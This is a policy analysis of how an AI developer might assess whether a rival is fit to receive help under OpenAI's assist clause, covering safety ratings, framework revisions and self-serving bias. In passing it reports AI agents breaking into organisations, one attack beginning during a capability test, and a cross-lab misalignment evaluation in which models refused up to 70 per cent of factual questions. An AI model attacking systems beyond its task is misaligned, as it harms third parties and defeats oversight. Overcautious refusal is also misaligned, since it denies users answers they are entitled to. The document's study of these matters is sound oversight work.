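Other motives are plausible too. *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026) reports that, two weeks before the second pause, OpenAI stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 ChatGPT plan because Astra was straining its computing capacity. Stopping a training run can free chips for paying customers. In August, sceptics had suggested that a safety pause might be marketing, or an excuse for a run that was going badly. OpenAI also continued to launch products, and Altman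 had said that the August pause would mainly affect later releases. An embedded evaluator could test these explanations by checking how the run was performing before it stopped and what the chips were used for afterwards.

Both pauses followed embarrassing incidents, when continuing would have drawn heavy criticism, so they are weaker evidence than restraint that nobody had demanded. They still weaken the argument that a developer would lose too much by stopping alone. Altman had discussed a joint pause with rival developers, according to Siddiqui, and two weeks later OpenAI paused without one.

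### When is a revision honest?

There is a good case for letting developers change their promises. They wrote the first frameworks when nobody knew which abilities would prove dangerous or which tests would detect them. A company that stuck to a badly placed threshold would spend its safety staff's time on the wrong problem. If assessors treated every revision as a broken promise, developers would promise little, or word their promises too vaguely for anyone to check.

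This defence works best when the company has learned something about the danger or the safeguard. If a test turns out to measure the wrong ability, replacing it makes everyone safer. The companies that weakened their promises to pause had mainly learned something about their rivals, and a rival's carelessness doesn't make a company's own model less dangerous. Anthropic had hoped in 2023 that other developers and governments would follow its example, and by 2026 it could reasonably conclude that not enough of them had. But it could have foreseen this, because Armstrong and colleagues had published their model of a careless race ten years earlier.

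The timing of a change helps to show whether a company is revising a promise or backing out of it. A company that changes a threshold years before any model approaches it has less to gain than one that does so just before a launch. The assessor should also ask what replaced the old promise. Version 3.0 of Anthropic's safety policy came with a public roadmap and regular risk reports, and outsiders have since used such reports to criticise the company. These additions make Anthropic more open, but they don't oblige it to stop development.

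Learning could explain why developers loosen more commitments than they tighten, because early promises may have been too ambitious. It does not explain why they announce the loosening less clearly, since a developer that revises honestly has little reason to hide the changes. California's SB 53 requires a developer to publish a justification within 30 days of a material change, and the European code asks for an account of how and why the framework changed. *Silent Revision* points out that developers can satisfy both without listing the individual changes, and proposes requiring them to do so. Even without such a law, an assessor can ask the candidate for a marked-up copy of every past revision, with a reason beside each weakened commitment. The work would take a few days, and a refusal would give the assessor reason to suspect the changes the candidate had not announced.

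### The White House accord

The White House accord that six companies signed in September 2026 gives an assessor a chance to start a record from the beginning. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, set out the four layers of control it calls for:

1. internal controls that monitor what models can do and how they behave, in training as well as in use, and prevent them from hacking other systems
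2. an internal team that checks whether those controls work
3. an independent outside auditor or evaluator
4. an independent committee of the board that receives the others' reports and ensures that the company fixes the problems

The accord creates no new legal duties. Trump called it "morally binding", and Amodei told reporters that it was only "a start" (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). It repeats some of the weaknesses that Wang and colleagues found in the 2023 commitments, which were often vague, included no means of monitoring, and placed the same demands on very different businesses. For example, the chip maker Nvidia signed the same text as OpenAI, and the word "independent" could mean several things. Most members of OpenAI's safety committee might count as independent because they are not employees, or might not count because they also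 sit on the company's board.

To use the accord as a test, an assessor would need to record what each signatory was already doing on the day it signed. METR had been working inside Anthropic since August, so Anthropic's use of an outside evaluator is not evidence of whether it keeps this promise. From 2028, Illinois will require large developers to have annual audits. An assessor would therefore learn most from the companies that had most to change, in the period before the law compels them. xAI published no explanation for any of the four framework revisions in *Silent Revision*. If it appointed an outside auditor in 2027 and let the auditor publish unfavorable findings, that would be better evidence of a kept promise than anything Anthropic could do under the accord.

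## Can the existing safety ratings of AI companies settle who qualifies?

Checking years of promises is slow, and several organisations already publish safety ratings of AI companies. If one of these ratings were good enough, a developer could apply the assist clause by looking up its rivals' scores.

### Three ratings and how they work

The broadest rating is the AI Safety Index, which the Future of Life Institute publishes about twice a year. The Summer 2026 edition, released in July, grades nine companies on 37 indicators in six domains:

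- **Risk assessment** (6 indicators) covers tests for dangerous capabilities, by the company and by outsiders.
- **Current harms** (9) covers safety benchmarks, privacy, serious incidents and military use.
- **Safety frameworks** (4) covers the published policies.
- **Existential safety** (4) covers plans, monitoring and research for AI that could match or exceed human abilities.
- **Governance and accountability** (4) covers legal structure and the treatment of whistleblowers.
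- **Information sharing** (10) covers disclosure, voluntary commitments and lobbying.

The institute's staff collected evidence up to 3 June 2026 and sent each company a survey, which five of the nine answered. Seven outside experts then gave letter grades, each in the domains they knew well. They graded against an absolute standard instead of ranking the companies. Each reviewer decided how much weight to give each indicator within a domain. The institute averaged the reviewers' grades in each domain, then averaged the six domain scores to get an overall score. An A is worth 4 points, a B 3, a C 2, a D 1 and an F 0, and a plus or minus shifts the score by about 0.3.

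| Company | Overall | Risk assessment | Current harms | Safety frameworks | Existential safety | Governance | Information sharing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ (2.66) | C+ | B- | B- | D+ | B | B+ |
| OpenAI | C (2.28) | C+ | C | C+ | D+ | C | B- |
| Google DeepMind | C (2.01) | C+ | C | C | D | C- | B- |
| Meta | D+ (1.32) | D+ | D- | C- | F | D+ | D+ |
| Z.ai | D- (0.88) | F | C- | D- | F | F | D |
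| Alibaba Cloud | D- (0.87) | F | C- | D- | F | D- | D |
| xAI | F (0.65) | D- | F | D | F | F | D |
| DeepSeek | F (0.47) | F | D- | F | F | F | D- |
| Mistral | F (0.33) | F | F | F | F | F | D- |

Letter grades are rounded down, so Anthropic missed a B- by only 0.04 points and OpenAI missed a C+ by 0.02. Companies score lowest on existential safety. Reviewers found that even the three leaders had "no explicit safety strategy" for it, and gave them credit mainly for their research and their support for outside researchers.

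*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) is much narrower in scope. The researchers, from the risk-management nonprofit SaferAI, compared the text of twelve safety frameworks with established practice in industries such as nuclear power and aviation. They scored each framework from 0 to 100 per cent on 65 weighted criteria, giving less credit for "we may consider" than for "we will". Anthropic scored highest at 34 per cent, followed by OpenAI at 33, and the median was 18. A company that combined the best practices from all twelve frameworks would score 54 per cent, so most could improve a great deal without devising new practices.

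The third rating, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), counts what companies disclose. It checked 13 companies against 100 indicators worth a point each. Two researchers scored every indicator independently and agreed 89 per cent of the time. The average score was about 41, with IBM at 95 and both xAI and the image-generation company Midjourney at 14. Many of the points are for information about training data, computing power, energy and water, which is little help in judging whether a company could handle AGI safely.

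Five frontier developers appear in all three ratings:

| Developer | AI Safety Index (out of 4.3) | Framework rating | Transparency Index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | 34% | 46 |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | 33% | 35 |
| Google DeepMind (Google for transparency) | 2.01 | 20% | 41 |
| Meta | 1.32 | 21% | 31 |
| xAI | 0.65 | 16% | 14 |

Anthropic is first and xAI last in every column, but the order of the other three depends on what the raters measured. Meta scores slightly higher than Google DeepMind on frameworks because it describes concrete threat scenarios and makes more detailed promises about monitoring after release. Google beats OpenAI on transparency partly because it discloses more about its training data. But OpenAI earned 60 per cent of the points on the indicators about risks, which matter more to an assessor, while Google earned 20 per cent.

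The agreement about first and last place is weaker evidence than three independent ratings would be. The institute took its indicators for safety frameworks from SaferAI and drew on SaferAI's evidence, although its own reviewers did the grading. All three teams also relied heavily on companies' public documents. They mostly measured whether a company is "safety-conscious". The safety index touches on whether a company is "value-aligned" by covering military use and lobbying, but none of the teams set out to grade that.

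### The same grades can give different answers

Suppose an assessor accepts every grade in the safety index. It still needs a rule for turning grades into a decision, and several plausible rules disagree:

| Rule | Who qualifies |
|---|---|
| The highest overall score | Anthropic |
| An overall average of B or better | Nobody |
| An overall average of C or better | Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind |
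| No domain below C | Nobody, because every company fails on existential safety |
| No domain below C, leaving out existential safety | Anthropic and OpenAI |
| No domain below C-, leaving out existential safety | Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind |

Google DeepMind passes the third rule by a hundredth of a point and fails the fifth only because of its C- for governance. The assessor may also be one of the companies in the table. Under the fifth rule, OpenAI and Anthropic could help only each other.

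Choosing the highest scorer always selects a company, even if every score is low. If the top three companies closed, the rule would select Meta, with a D+. The rule can't establish that a candidate is good enough, though it might help an assessor choose between two that are.

Leaving out existential safety is the most questionable choice in the table, because it is the domain closest to what OpenAI was worried about when it wrote the clause. One argument for omitting it is that nobody yet knows how to control AI much more capable than people, so a low grade reflects the state of the science more than the company. That is a fair defence of the company, but it doesn't make the company any safer to help. If no developer has a credible plan for controlling such AI, an assessor should probably not hand its model weights to any of them. It could still share safety research, which might help someone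 find a plan.

The ranking is much more reliable than the verdict on who qualifies. Anthropic's published letter grades equal or beat every other company's in every domain, so no weighting of those grades would put a rival above it. Before rounding, OpenAI scores slightly higher on risk assessment. An assessor can therefore be fairly confident about which company these reviewers thought best without knowing whether it is good enough to qualify.

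### When to use a gate and when to use an average

An average lets a company's strengths make up for its weaknesses. A company with five A's and an F for existential safety would average 3.33, which is a B+. Averaging is reasonable when two practices serve the same purpose. For example, outside testing and bug bounties both find flaws, so a company that does a lot of one needs less of the other. But averaging makes no sense when one failure would undo the company's other precautions, as the theft of model weights would.

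Gates reject some fit candidates, because every grade contains some error. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a fit candidate has a 90 per cent chance of passing any one gate and an unfit candidate has a 50 per cent chance. With one gate, a pass is only 1.8 times as likely from a fit candidate. With five independent gates, 59 per cent of fit candidates and 3 per cent of unfit ones pass them all, so a pass is about 19 times as likely from a fit candidate, but the assessor turns away 41 per cent of fit candidates. That may be worth it for irreversible help, where the bar is high. For milder help, averaging the grades would reject fewer fit candidates.

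Averaging also reduces the effect of one reviewer's mistake, but a single reviewer can still determine whether a company passes a gate. Suppose four reviewers had each given OpenAI a C for governance. If one had given a D instead, the average would have dropped to 1.75, a C-, and OpenAI would have failed the fifth rule. The institute keeps individual grades confidential, so an assessor cannot tell whether the reviewers behind a C agreed or whether one gave a B and another a D.

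An assessor would do best to set a few gates, on matters where failure is disastrous and the evidence is good, and to average the scores on everything else. The framework ratings help the assessor decide how high to set the gates. On governance, the median company scores 20 per cent, but a company that combined its peers' best practices would score 75 per cent. A demanding gate is fair in this case, because candidates can meet it by doing what others already do. On analysing and evaluating risk, even the combined best practices would score only 39 per cent, so a high gate would exclude everyone. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), from the research organisation FAR.AI, proposes a minimum standard for safeguards against misuse that consists entirely of defences some developers already use.

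### What the raters could not see

All three ratings depend largely on what companies choose to reveal. The institute concedes that it struggles to distinguish poor practice from poor transparency, and that it has to assume official reports are truthful. Scores also depend on how much effort a company puts into dealing with the raters. Wan and colleagues discussed draft scores with companies, which raised the final scores by almost 10 points on average and one company's by 19. For comparison, Anthropic leads OpenAI by 11 points on that index.

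This is less of a problem for the assist clause than for a consumer guide. If a candidate scores low because it disclosed too little, an assessor can ask for more evidence, and a candidate that wants another company's model weights has a strong reason to supply it. Outsiders can also test released models without the company's help. *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* (Whitehead, 2026) reported large differences in how leading models behave as autonomous agents, with open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, doing worst. Such tests do not show how a company handles models it has not released.

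The safety index lacks evidence on how well companies protect their model weights, and this gap is harder to work around. Wan and colleagues credited 8 of their 13 companies with disclosing measures against theft, but a company gets that credit for describing its measures, however weak they are. A candidate could pass every rule in the table above and still have security that a criminal gang could defeat.

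The institute also warns that its ratings may undervalue safety culture, which is difficult to document. The ratings do cover whistleblowing, and reviewers marked Meta down for enforcing a non-disparagement agreement. But the evidence stops in early June, before OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face and before OpenAI fired three safety researchers. OpenAI's C for governance was the lowest grade that passes the fifth rule, so it could fail if reviewers lowered that grade even slightly over either event. The cutoff probably hurt Anthropic, because reviewers criticized it for having no independent audit and METR's assessment there didn't begin until August.

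#### Chinese companies

Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek and Z.ai received a D- at best, but one could object that the index favours Western practices. American companies often publish voluntary safety policies, while Chinese companies must register algorithms with the state and assess security before release, or face heavy fines or the loss of their licences. One indicator is whether a company has reported to a scheme run by the G7, which does not include China.

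The Future of Life Institute tried to allow for this. It gave reviewers a summary of Chinese law for each domain, and one of the seven reviewers, Yi Zeng, heads an AI safety institute in Beijing. Mistral, a French company, received the lowest score. The low grades also have a substantive basis, since none of the three Chinese companies has published a safety framework, and the Chinese incident-reporting rule that the institute describes covers unlawful content, not catastrophes. In its recommendations, the institute calls leaving existential safety entirely to the government "complete passivity".

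That is a reasonable criticism of a company that might build AGI. But a company that publishes little and answers mainly to regulators may get an F only because reviewers had nothing to grade. An assessor considering a Chinese candidate should ask for its filings and security assessments before relying on the grade.

#### A rater with a cause

The Future of Life Institute, which publishes the index, also campaigns publicly on AI, and one of the index's indicators comes close to testing whether a company agrees with those campaigns. It records whether the company has endorsed an October 2025 statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it is safe and the public strongly supports it. A developer could be very careful and still think such a ban unworkable. The indicator is particularly unsuitable for the assist clause, because only a company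 close to building AGI can qualify for help, and such a company is unlikely to support a ban on superintelligence, the next step.

The indicator can't have mattered much in practice. If reviewers weighted all ten indicators in its domain equally, it would make up one sixtieth of the overall score, and moving from an F to an A on it would add 0.07 points, whereas Anthropic leads OpenAI by 0.38. Z.ai was the only company whose chief executive signed, and it still received a D for information sharing. It finished fifth, 0.01 points above Alibaba Cloud, so the signature might have put it ahead.

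A larger worry is that the institute also chooses the other indicators and the reviewers. Its best defence is publishing the evidence the reviewers saw, so an assessor that distrusts the panel could ask different experts to grade the same material. The other raters have connections to the industry too. SaferAI helped G42, a company in Abu Dhabi, write its safety framework, which Stelling and colleagues then placed third. They disclosed this and published their reasons for every score, so readers can check whether they were generous to G42.

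### Do good grades predict good conduct?

An assessor wants to know what a candidate will do after it receives help, but none of the three ratings comes with a test of whether high scorers later behave better. Stelling and colleagues say they are assuming a link between better frameworks and lower risk.

The evidence is mixed on whether safety ratings can settle who qualifies. In the index's December 2025 edition, Anthropic and OpenAI shared the top grade, a C+. Two months later, Anthropic replaced the framework that Stelling and colleagues had ranked first, and the new version dropped the company's promise to pause. The index's next edition criticised the change, but Anthropic's overall grade was still a C+.

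Agents from OpenAI and Anthropic, the two highest-rated developers, later carried out break-ins (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026, *AISN #79*). The attack on Hugging Face began during one of OpenAI's own tests for dangerous capabilities, which fall under risk assessment, the domain where OpenAI led the index. A comparatively good grade for risk assessment therefore does not guarantee that the assessments themselves are safe. The ratings were not necessarily backwards, since lower-rated companies may not have looked for such incidents.

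Other evidence supports the ratings. When FAR.AI tested the safeguards of four leading models in July 2026, it broke Google's and xAI's for less than $300 each, but could not break Anthropic's or OpenAI's. xAI, which does poorly in all three ratings, had promised in its framework to share evaluation results, but released Grok 4 without a system card.

The reviewers' comments may be more useful than their grades. The reviewers pointed out that OpenAI had completed outside testing only after a period of broad internal use, which therefore went largely unassessed. The index recommended that the company evaluate the risks of internal use earlier. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were running on models OpenAI had not released. The reviewers did not foresee the attack, but an assessor that read their comments would have known to ask what OpenAI's models could do during internal use, before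 outside testing.

Scores can also change quickly. Among the six companies in every edition of the Transparency Index, Meta and OpenAI ranked first and second in 2023 but were the bottom two by 2025. Some of their fall reflects a real decline in transparency, since several companies stopped disclosing things they had disclosed before. But Wan and colleagues kept only 9 of the 100 indicators unchanged in 2025, so some of it may come from the changes to the indicators.

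To test the ratings properly, researchers would take an old set of grades, choose which outcomes to measure before looking at the results, and check whether higher-rated companies did better. Outsiders would have to be able to observe the outcomes whether or not the company cooperates, such as how well its released models resist misuse. The Future of Life Institute has published four editions of its ratings since November 2024, so researchers could start now. A convincing result would take time, because only three companies scored a C or better in the latest edition, and a rating with no predictive value would put three companies in the right order one time in six. Until someone does this, an assessor that assigned a likelihood ratio to a C+ would be guessing.

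## How does competition bias one developer's judgment of another?

Under the assist clause, a competitor sets the threshold that decides whether OpenAI or Anthropic passes a safety rating. A developer that wants to keep racing has a reason to find every rival unfit, because a fit rival close to AGI would oblige it to stop. But if the developer is short of money and hoping for a merger, or wants a truce or a share of a rival's computing power, it has a reason to find that rival fit. Calling the rival "value-aligned" would then let it present a business deal as a sacrifice for humanity.

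OpenAI's directors were in that second position in November 2023. They discussed a merger with Anthropic within days of dismissing Altman and had little time to examine Anthropic's safety work. Leniency can also be the more dangerous error, since helping an unfit candidate in the earlier example did twice as much harm as helping a fit one did good.

A developer could lie about its opinion of a rival, but self-serving bias may also distort the opinion itself. This bias is the tendency to judge what benefits oneself as fair or true, often without noticing.

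### One court file, two readings

The best-known experiment on this bias is a mock lawsuit. In *Biased Judgments of Fairness in Bargaining*, Babcock, Loewenstein and colleagues (1995) had pairs of people play a motorcyclist and the car driver he was suing for $100,000. Both read the same 27 pages of testimony from a real Texas case. They had 30 minutes to settle, and every five minutes without agreement cost each side $5,000 in imaginary legal fees. If they didn't settle, the driver owed the motorcyclist $30,560, the amount awarded by a judge who had read the same file. Before negotiating, each person guessed the judge's award and could earn a small bonus for coming within $5,000.

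Some participants learned which side they were on before reading the file, and the others learned it only after reading the file and making their guess. When people knew their side first, 28 per cent of pairs failed to settle, compared with 6 per cent when they learned it afterwards. According to Autor (2006), in *Bargaining, Perception, Advocacy and Bias*, the design was based on the idea that people find it easier to take in information in a biased way than to change an unbiased estimate they have already made.

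The true effect is probably smaller. In *Biased judgements of fairness in bargaining*, Hippel and Hoeppner (2019) repeated the experiment in a computer laboratory. Knowing one's side first again made settlement less likely, but the effect was much smaller, and one of their statistical analyses favoured no effect. They still judged the replication successful, and found that how people weighed the legal arguments fully explained the difference in settlements.

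There is stronger evidence that taking a side changes people's predictions. In *Lawyers’ Role-Induced Bias Arises Fast and Persists Despite Intervention*, Spamann (2020) randomly assigned 391 law students to argue for the government, argue for the defendant or play the judge in a mock Supreme Court case. Afterwards they predicted who would win the real case. Half of the government's advocates predicted a government win, compared with 40 per cent of the judges and a fifth of the defendant's advocates. Most students had learned their side less than an hour before, and their bias was about as large as that of students who had known for five days.

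An assessor's staff know which company they work for before they assess a rival, and they can't forget it. Telling them to investigate impartially may not be enough to prevent bias. *Role Induced Bias in Court* (Engel and Glockner, 2014) describes an experiment by Dan Simon and colleagues in which people investigated a case of cheating on behalf of either a university or the accused student. Although they were instructed to be fair and objective, their judgments still favoured the side they worked for.

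### Auditors and hired advisers

Auditors, much like assessors, examine another organisation's records and decide whether to approve them. Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman (2010), in *Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias*, gave 139 auditors at a large American accounting firm five cases in which the accounting rules had no clear answer. Half read that the company under review had hired them, and half that an outside investor had. The first group approved the company's accounts 29 per cent of the time, and the second 21 per cent. The first group's own valuations were also more favourable to the company, but that difference was not statistically significant.

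An eight-point gap is modest, but the manipulation was only a line of text about an imaginary client. The auditors also had unusual reasons to be careful. The consent form mentioned auditor independence and bias, and all of them had come from Arthur Andersen, an accounting firm that collapsed after a criminal conviction.

In a second experiment, 112 members of the public played the buyer or seller of a company, or an adviser to one of them. After advising their clients, the advisers gave a valuation that only the experimenter would see, and could earn $3 if it came within $3 million of the experts' figure of $14 million. The sellers' advisers valued the company at $17.6 million on average and the buyers' advisers at $9.8 million. When asked how far their role had influenced their valuations, the sellers' advisers admitted to an average of $0.9 million and the buyers' advisers to $0.1 million.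 Together they acknowledged only about $1 million of the $7.8 million gap.

Moore and colleagues paid some advisers a flat fee, some according to the sale price and some according to whether the client wanted to hire them again. The form of payment made no significant difference to the private valuations. A third experiment, in which every adviser received a flat fee, produced the same kind of gap whether or not advisers had met their clients. Of these advisers, 57 per cent bet that their valuations were within $1.5 million of the experts' valuations, but only 25 per cent had valuations that close.

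These results suggest that working for one side can be enough to bias people, even if they gain nothing from the outcome. A developer therefore might not avoid bias by giving the decision to employees who own no shares. A stake worth billions could still make the bias worse. The experiments can't rule that out, because each had only 56 advisers, with a few dollars at stake.

### Why a biased assessor will feel fair

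People are poor at noticing their own bias, so a biased assessor may not know to correct for it or hand the decision to someone else. *The Bias Blind Spot* (Pronin, Lin and Ross, 2002) found that people thought themselves less prone to various biases than the average American, their classmates or other travellers at an airport. In a follow-up, people who had rated themselves better than average read a description of that tendency, and most still said their ratings were accurate or too modest.

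Those studies had only 24 to 91 participants each. *Agency and self-other asymmetries in perceived bias and shortcomings* (Chandrashekar, Yeung and colleagues, 2021) repeated two of them with 969 people in all and confirmed the main result. Participants rated themselves as less biased than others by about one standard deviation, a large effect by the standards of psychology. They also thought they had fewer ordinary failings, such as procrastination, but that difference was only about a third as large.

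One explanation is that people judge themselves by their intentions, which they can observe directly, and others by their behaviour. A developer's leaders remember how much they worried before weakening a safety promise, but when a rival weakens one, they see only the new wording. Professional training may not prevent this. *Conflicts of Interest and the Case of Auditor Independence* (Moore, Tetlock and colleagues, 2006) argues that professionals are often unaware of how far conflicts of interest have compromised them. Chandrashekar and colleagues cite research in which doctors thought that drug companies' gifts influenced their colleagues but not themselves.

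### What individuals can do about it

Warning people about the bias does not seem to work. *Creating Convergence* (Babcock, Loewenstein and Issacharoff, 1997) describes earlier research in which participants in the motorcycle case who learned about the bias expected their opponents to show it but thought themselves immune. Spamann reminded half the students in two of his classes that they were no longer advocates and should answer as neutral observers. The gap between the two sides was 26 percentage points with the reminder and 31 among the other students who had received their roles in class, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

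A more demanding exercise, writing down the weaknesses in one's own side's case, did work. Babcock and colleagues ran the motorcycle case with 98 business students and asked half of them to do this. Among the pairs who weren't asked, 35 per cent failed to settle, and the motorcyclists expected the judge to award about $21,800 more than the drivers did. Among those who had listed weaknesses, only 4 per cent of pairs failed to settle, and the gap was about $4,700. The study was small, with 49 pairs, and it measured whether the two sides agreed, not whether either was right.

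An assessor can copy the exercise, but it has to know which case it is inclined to make. If it wants to keep racing, it should list the reasons the candidate might be fit and the weaknesses of the assessor's own safety work; if it wants a merger, it should list the reasons the candidate might be unfit. Since people judge their own leanings badly, it would be safer to write both lists before discussing a verdict.

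Spamann mentions a second remedy that worked, from a 2018 experiment by Mark Schweizer. Participants estimated each input to a probability calculation separately and then saw the result. This method is well suited to the likelihood ratios described earlier. Before learning whether the candidate had let an auditor publish without approval, staff could estimate what share of fit developers, and what share of unfit ones, would do so. They would find it harder to adjust those estimates later to suit the company, particularly if they had signed and dated them.

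### From the laboratory to the company

The experiments mostly used students and small sums, and lasted about an hour. A developer would have months, expert staff and lawyers, so it might notice errors that a student would miss. But it would also have more time to build a case for the answer it wants. Babcock and colleagues cite evidence that experienced trial lawyers and union negotiators show the bias too.

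*Explaining Bargaining Impasse* (Babcock and Loewenstein, 1997) describes a field study of pay negotiations between teachers' unions and school boards in Pennsylvania. Each side listed the nearby districts it considered comparable, and the districts the unions chose tended to have higher salaries than those the boards chose. A developer assessing another also has to choose a comparison. Anthropic's safety framework looks weak beside the nuclear industry's practices and strong beside xAI's framework, and both comparisons are reasonable. The assessor should therefore choose its comparison before looking at a particular candidate.

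Companies also differ from experiments in how people join a side. An experimenter assigns people at random, so any difference between the sides must come from the assignment or from chance. AI researchers choose their employers, often because they already trust one and distrust another. This probably makes their judgments more partisan, but a disagreement is not always bias, because somebody who left OpenAI after seeing how it handled a safety problem knows something that an outsider doesn't.

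The averages also don't show how much bias differs between people. Spamann pointed out that a gap of 30 percentage points could occur even if 70 per cent of the students were unbiased. A developer might have many unbiased employees and still reach a biased decision if its biased employees run the assessment.

### A rival's safety device

*American Society of Mechanical Engineers v. Hydrolevel*, which the US Supreme Court decided in 1982, shows how a competitor can influence a safety judgment that appears to come from a neutral body. The society (ASME) published a boiler safety code that most American states had written into law. Hydrolevel made a device that shut off a boiler's fuel when the water ran low. Unlike competing devices, it included a time delay.

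McDonnell & Miller had dominated this market for decades, but in 1971 it lost an important customer to Hydrolevel. John James, a McDonnell & Miller vice-president, was also vice-chairman of the ASME subcommittee that interpreted the relevant part of the code. He and the subcommittee's chairman, T. R. Hardin, helped draft a letter asking ASME whether a device with a time delay would be acceptable. ASME passed the letter to Hardin, who warned in his reply that the water might fall to a dangerous level during the delay. McDonnell & Miller's sales staff then used the reply to tell customers that Hydrolevel's product violated the code.

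By the time Hydrolevel complained, James had become chairman of the subcommittee. He stayed out of the subcommittee's review of the complaint but then helped draft an important sentence of the reply. The Supreme Court held, six to three, that ASME was liable under competition law for what its volunteers had done in its name.

This was worse than unconscious bias, because the two men arranged both the question and the answer. But a sincere engineer could also have worried about a time delay, so anyone who saw only the ASME letter would have struggled to tell whether the concern was sincere or self-interested. An assessor of AI developers could similarly ask whether a candidate has a feature that the assessor's own safety framework happens to contain, get a truthful no, and declare the candidate unsafe. The candidate should therefore see the questions as well as the verdict, and be able to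 argue that the assessor asked the wrong questions.

### Companies founded on distrust

Several frontier developers were started by people who judged an existing one unfit. Altman told Musk in a May 2015 email, later made public through Musk's lawsuit, that if AI was coming anyway, it would be "good for someone other than Google to do it first". They founded OpenAI that year. In September 2017, Brockman and Sutskever wrote to Musk that they shared his concern that DeepMind's Demis Hassabis could create an "AGI dictatorship". They also worried about giving Musk too much control.

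Seven months later, OpenAI promised in its Charter to help any fit project that came close to AGI first. Google's DeepMind was the most obvious candidate, and OpenAI's founders had started the company partly to keep AGI out of Google's hands. If DeepMind had taken a clear lead, they might have judged it fit, but they would have had to conclude that one of their main reasons for founding OpenAI was mistaken.

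Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021. One of them, Amodei, has since said that a company's leaders need to be trustworthy and sincere, and that anyone who works for leaders without these qualities is contributing to something bad. Musk founded xAI in 2023 after accusing OpenAI of training its models to be politically correct instead of truthful. He has also said he helped start OpenAI because Larry Page of Google did not take AI safety seriously enough.

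Each company then recruited people who found its founders' reasons convincing. If Anthropic judged OpenAI fit to receive its help, many Anthropic employees would wonder why they had left OpenAI or turned down a job there. Coxon said Anthropic's staff believed that no rival would be as responsible, which is what one would expect from a company with this history.

The distrust may still be justified. When Jan Leike resigned from OpenAI, he complained that his team lacked computing power and wrote that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products" (quoted in Goldman, 2026). He joined Anthropic less than two weeks later. An assessor at Anthropic should give his statement some weight, since he had worked inside OpenAI, but should also look for confirmation from people who did not go to a competitor.

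### When OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other

In the summer of 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI tested each other's models for signs of misalignment. Anthropic examined GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini, and OpenAI examined Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, according to eWeek's *OpenAI and Anthropic Stress-Tested Each Other’s AI*. Each company used its own internal tests, and they switched off some of the usual safeguards to see how the models themselves behaved. Both published their results in August.

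Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI found a seriously misaligned model when they tested each other's models. *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise* reports that OpenAI's o3 was better aligned than Anthropic's own Claude Opus 4 on most of the qualities Anthropic measured. The other three OpenAI models did worse than comparable Claude models, especially in their willingness to help with harmful requests. That help included detailed instructions for making drugs, according to Techzine's *Anthropic and OpenAI publish joint alignment tests* (2025). OpenAI found that the Claude models were good at obeying a developer's instructions over a user's. In one test of factual accuracy, they refused to answer up to 70 per cent of the questions, which reduced their errors but made them less useful.

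Anthropic's result for o3 is the strongest evidence here that a rival can judge fairly, because it was commercially awkward. A company that wanted only to embarrass OpenAI would have left it out or chosen different tests. A dispute between the companies also did not end the exercise. At the start of August, Anthropic cut off OpenAI's ordinary access to Claude for allegedly breaking its terms of service, but said it would still allow access for safety testing.

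But the exercise was much easier than applying the assist clause, since neither company had to give up anything if the other did well. By the time the results came out, OpenAI had replaced the model Anthropic praised with GPT-5. Each company also knew that the other was about to publish a report on its models, which gave both a reason to be polite. The companies tested how models behave, which reveals little about whether a company protects its weights or would delay a launch. OpenAI said that the tests were not full-scale threat models, and Anthropic's researchers called the science of such evaluations "new and far from mature".

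Assessors could also quote the results in Anthropic's report accurately and still reach opposite conclusions about OpenAI. One that wanted a deal could cite o3, OpenAI's most advanced reasoning model in the tests, as evidence of what the company could achieve when it tried, while one that wanted to keep racing could cite GPT-4o, which many more people used, as evidence of what the company was willing to release.

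### Did OpenAI already owe Anthropic its help?

If the assist clause already applied, as some observers argued in 2026, Anthropic would be the obvious candidate for OpenAI's help, since it has the top grade in the safety index. But to prove that OpenAI owed Anthropic that help, someone would have to show that AGI was probably less than two years away, that Anthropic would come close to it first, that Anthropic was fit to receive help, and that the promise still held.

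OpenAI's plans give some support to the first claim. In October 2025 Altman said the company aimed to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. OpenAI could reply that a target is not a forecast, and that a system that does AI research might still be unable to do "most economically valuable work".

The second claim is harder to establish. METR's estimate of Anthropic's acceleration compared the company with its own past, not with OpenAI. In its Charter, OpenAI promised help to a project that comes close to AGI "before we do", so if the two companies are about equally close, OpenAI can say that nobody got there first. Outsiders cannot tell which company is closer, because both have unreleased models.

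OpenAI's 2026 principles neither repeated nor withdrew the promise. According to index.vn, the company described itself there as "a much larger force in the world" than it had been a few years earlier. It therefore has far more to lose by stopping than it did in 2018, and a stronger reason to decide that the promise's conditions do not apply.

That leaves Anthropic's fitness, on which the same facts support either verdict:

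| What happened | If OpenAI wants to keep racing | If OpenAI wants a deal |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic dropped its promise to pause | It abandoned its most important commitment when keeping it became difficult | It revised openly a promise that rivals would not match, and added regular risk reports |
| It refused the Defense Department's terms | It put its own judgment above an elected government's | It kept to its limits at serious risk to the company |
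| It disclosed four break-ins by its models | Its models attacked real organisations and it took months to notice | It searched its records and reported what it found |
| It let METR publish a critical assessment | It removed most of the evidence METR found most informative | It let an outsider contradict it just before it sold shares |
| Its founders kept control | Nobody outside can reliably stop them | Investors cannot force them to hurry |

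Every entry in the table is defensible, and small differences in interpretation add up. Two assessors might both start with a 40 per cent probability that Anthropic is fit and treat the five facts as independent. One might think each fact is 1.5 times as likely if Anthropic is fit, and the other might think each is 1.5 times as likely if it is unfit. The first would end at 84 per cent and the second at 8 per cent, although they agree about everything that happened. If the bar for helping were 67 per cent, the first would help Anthropic and the second would refuse.

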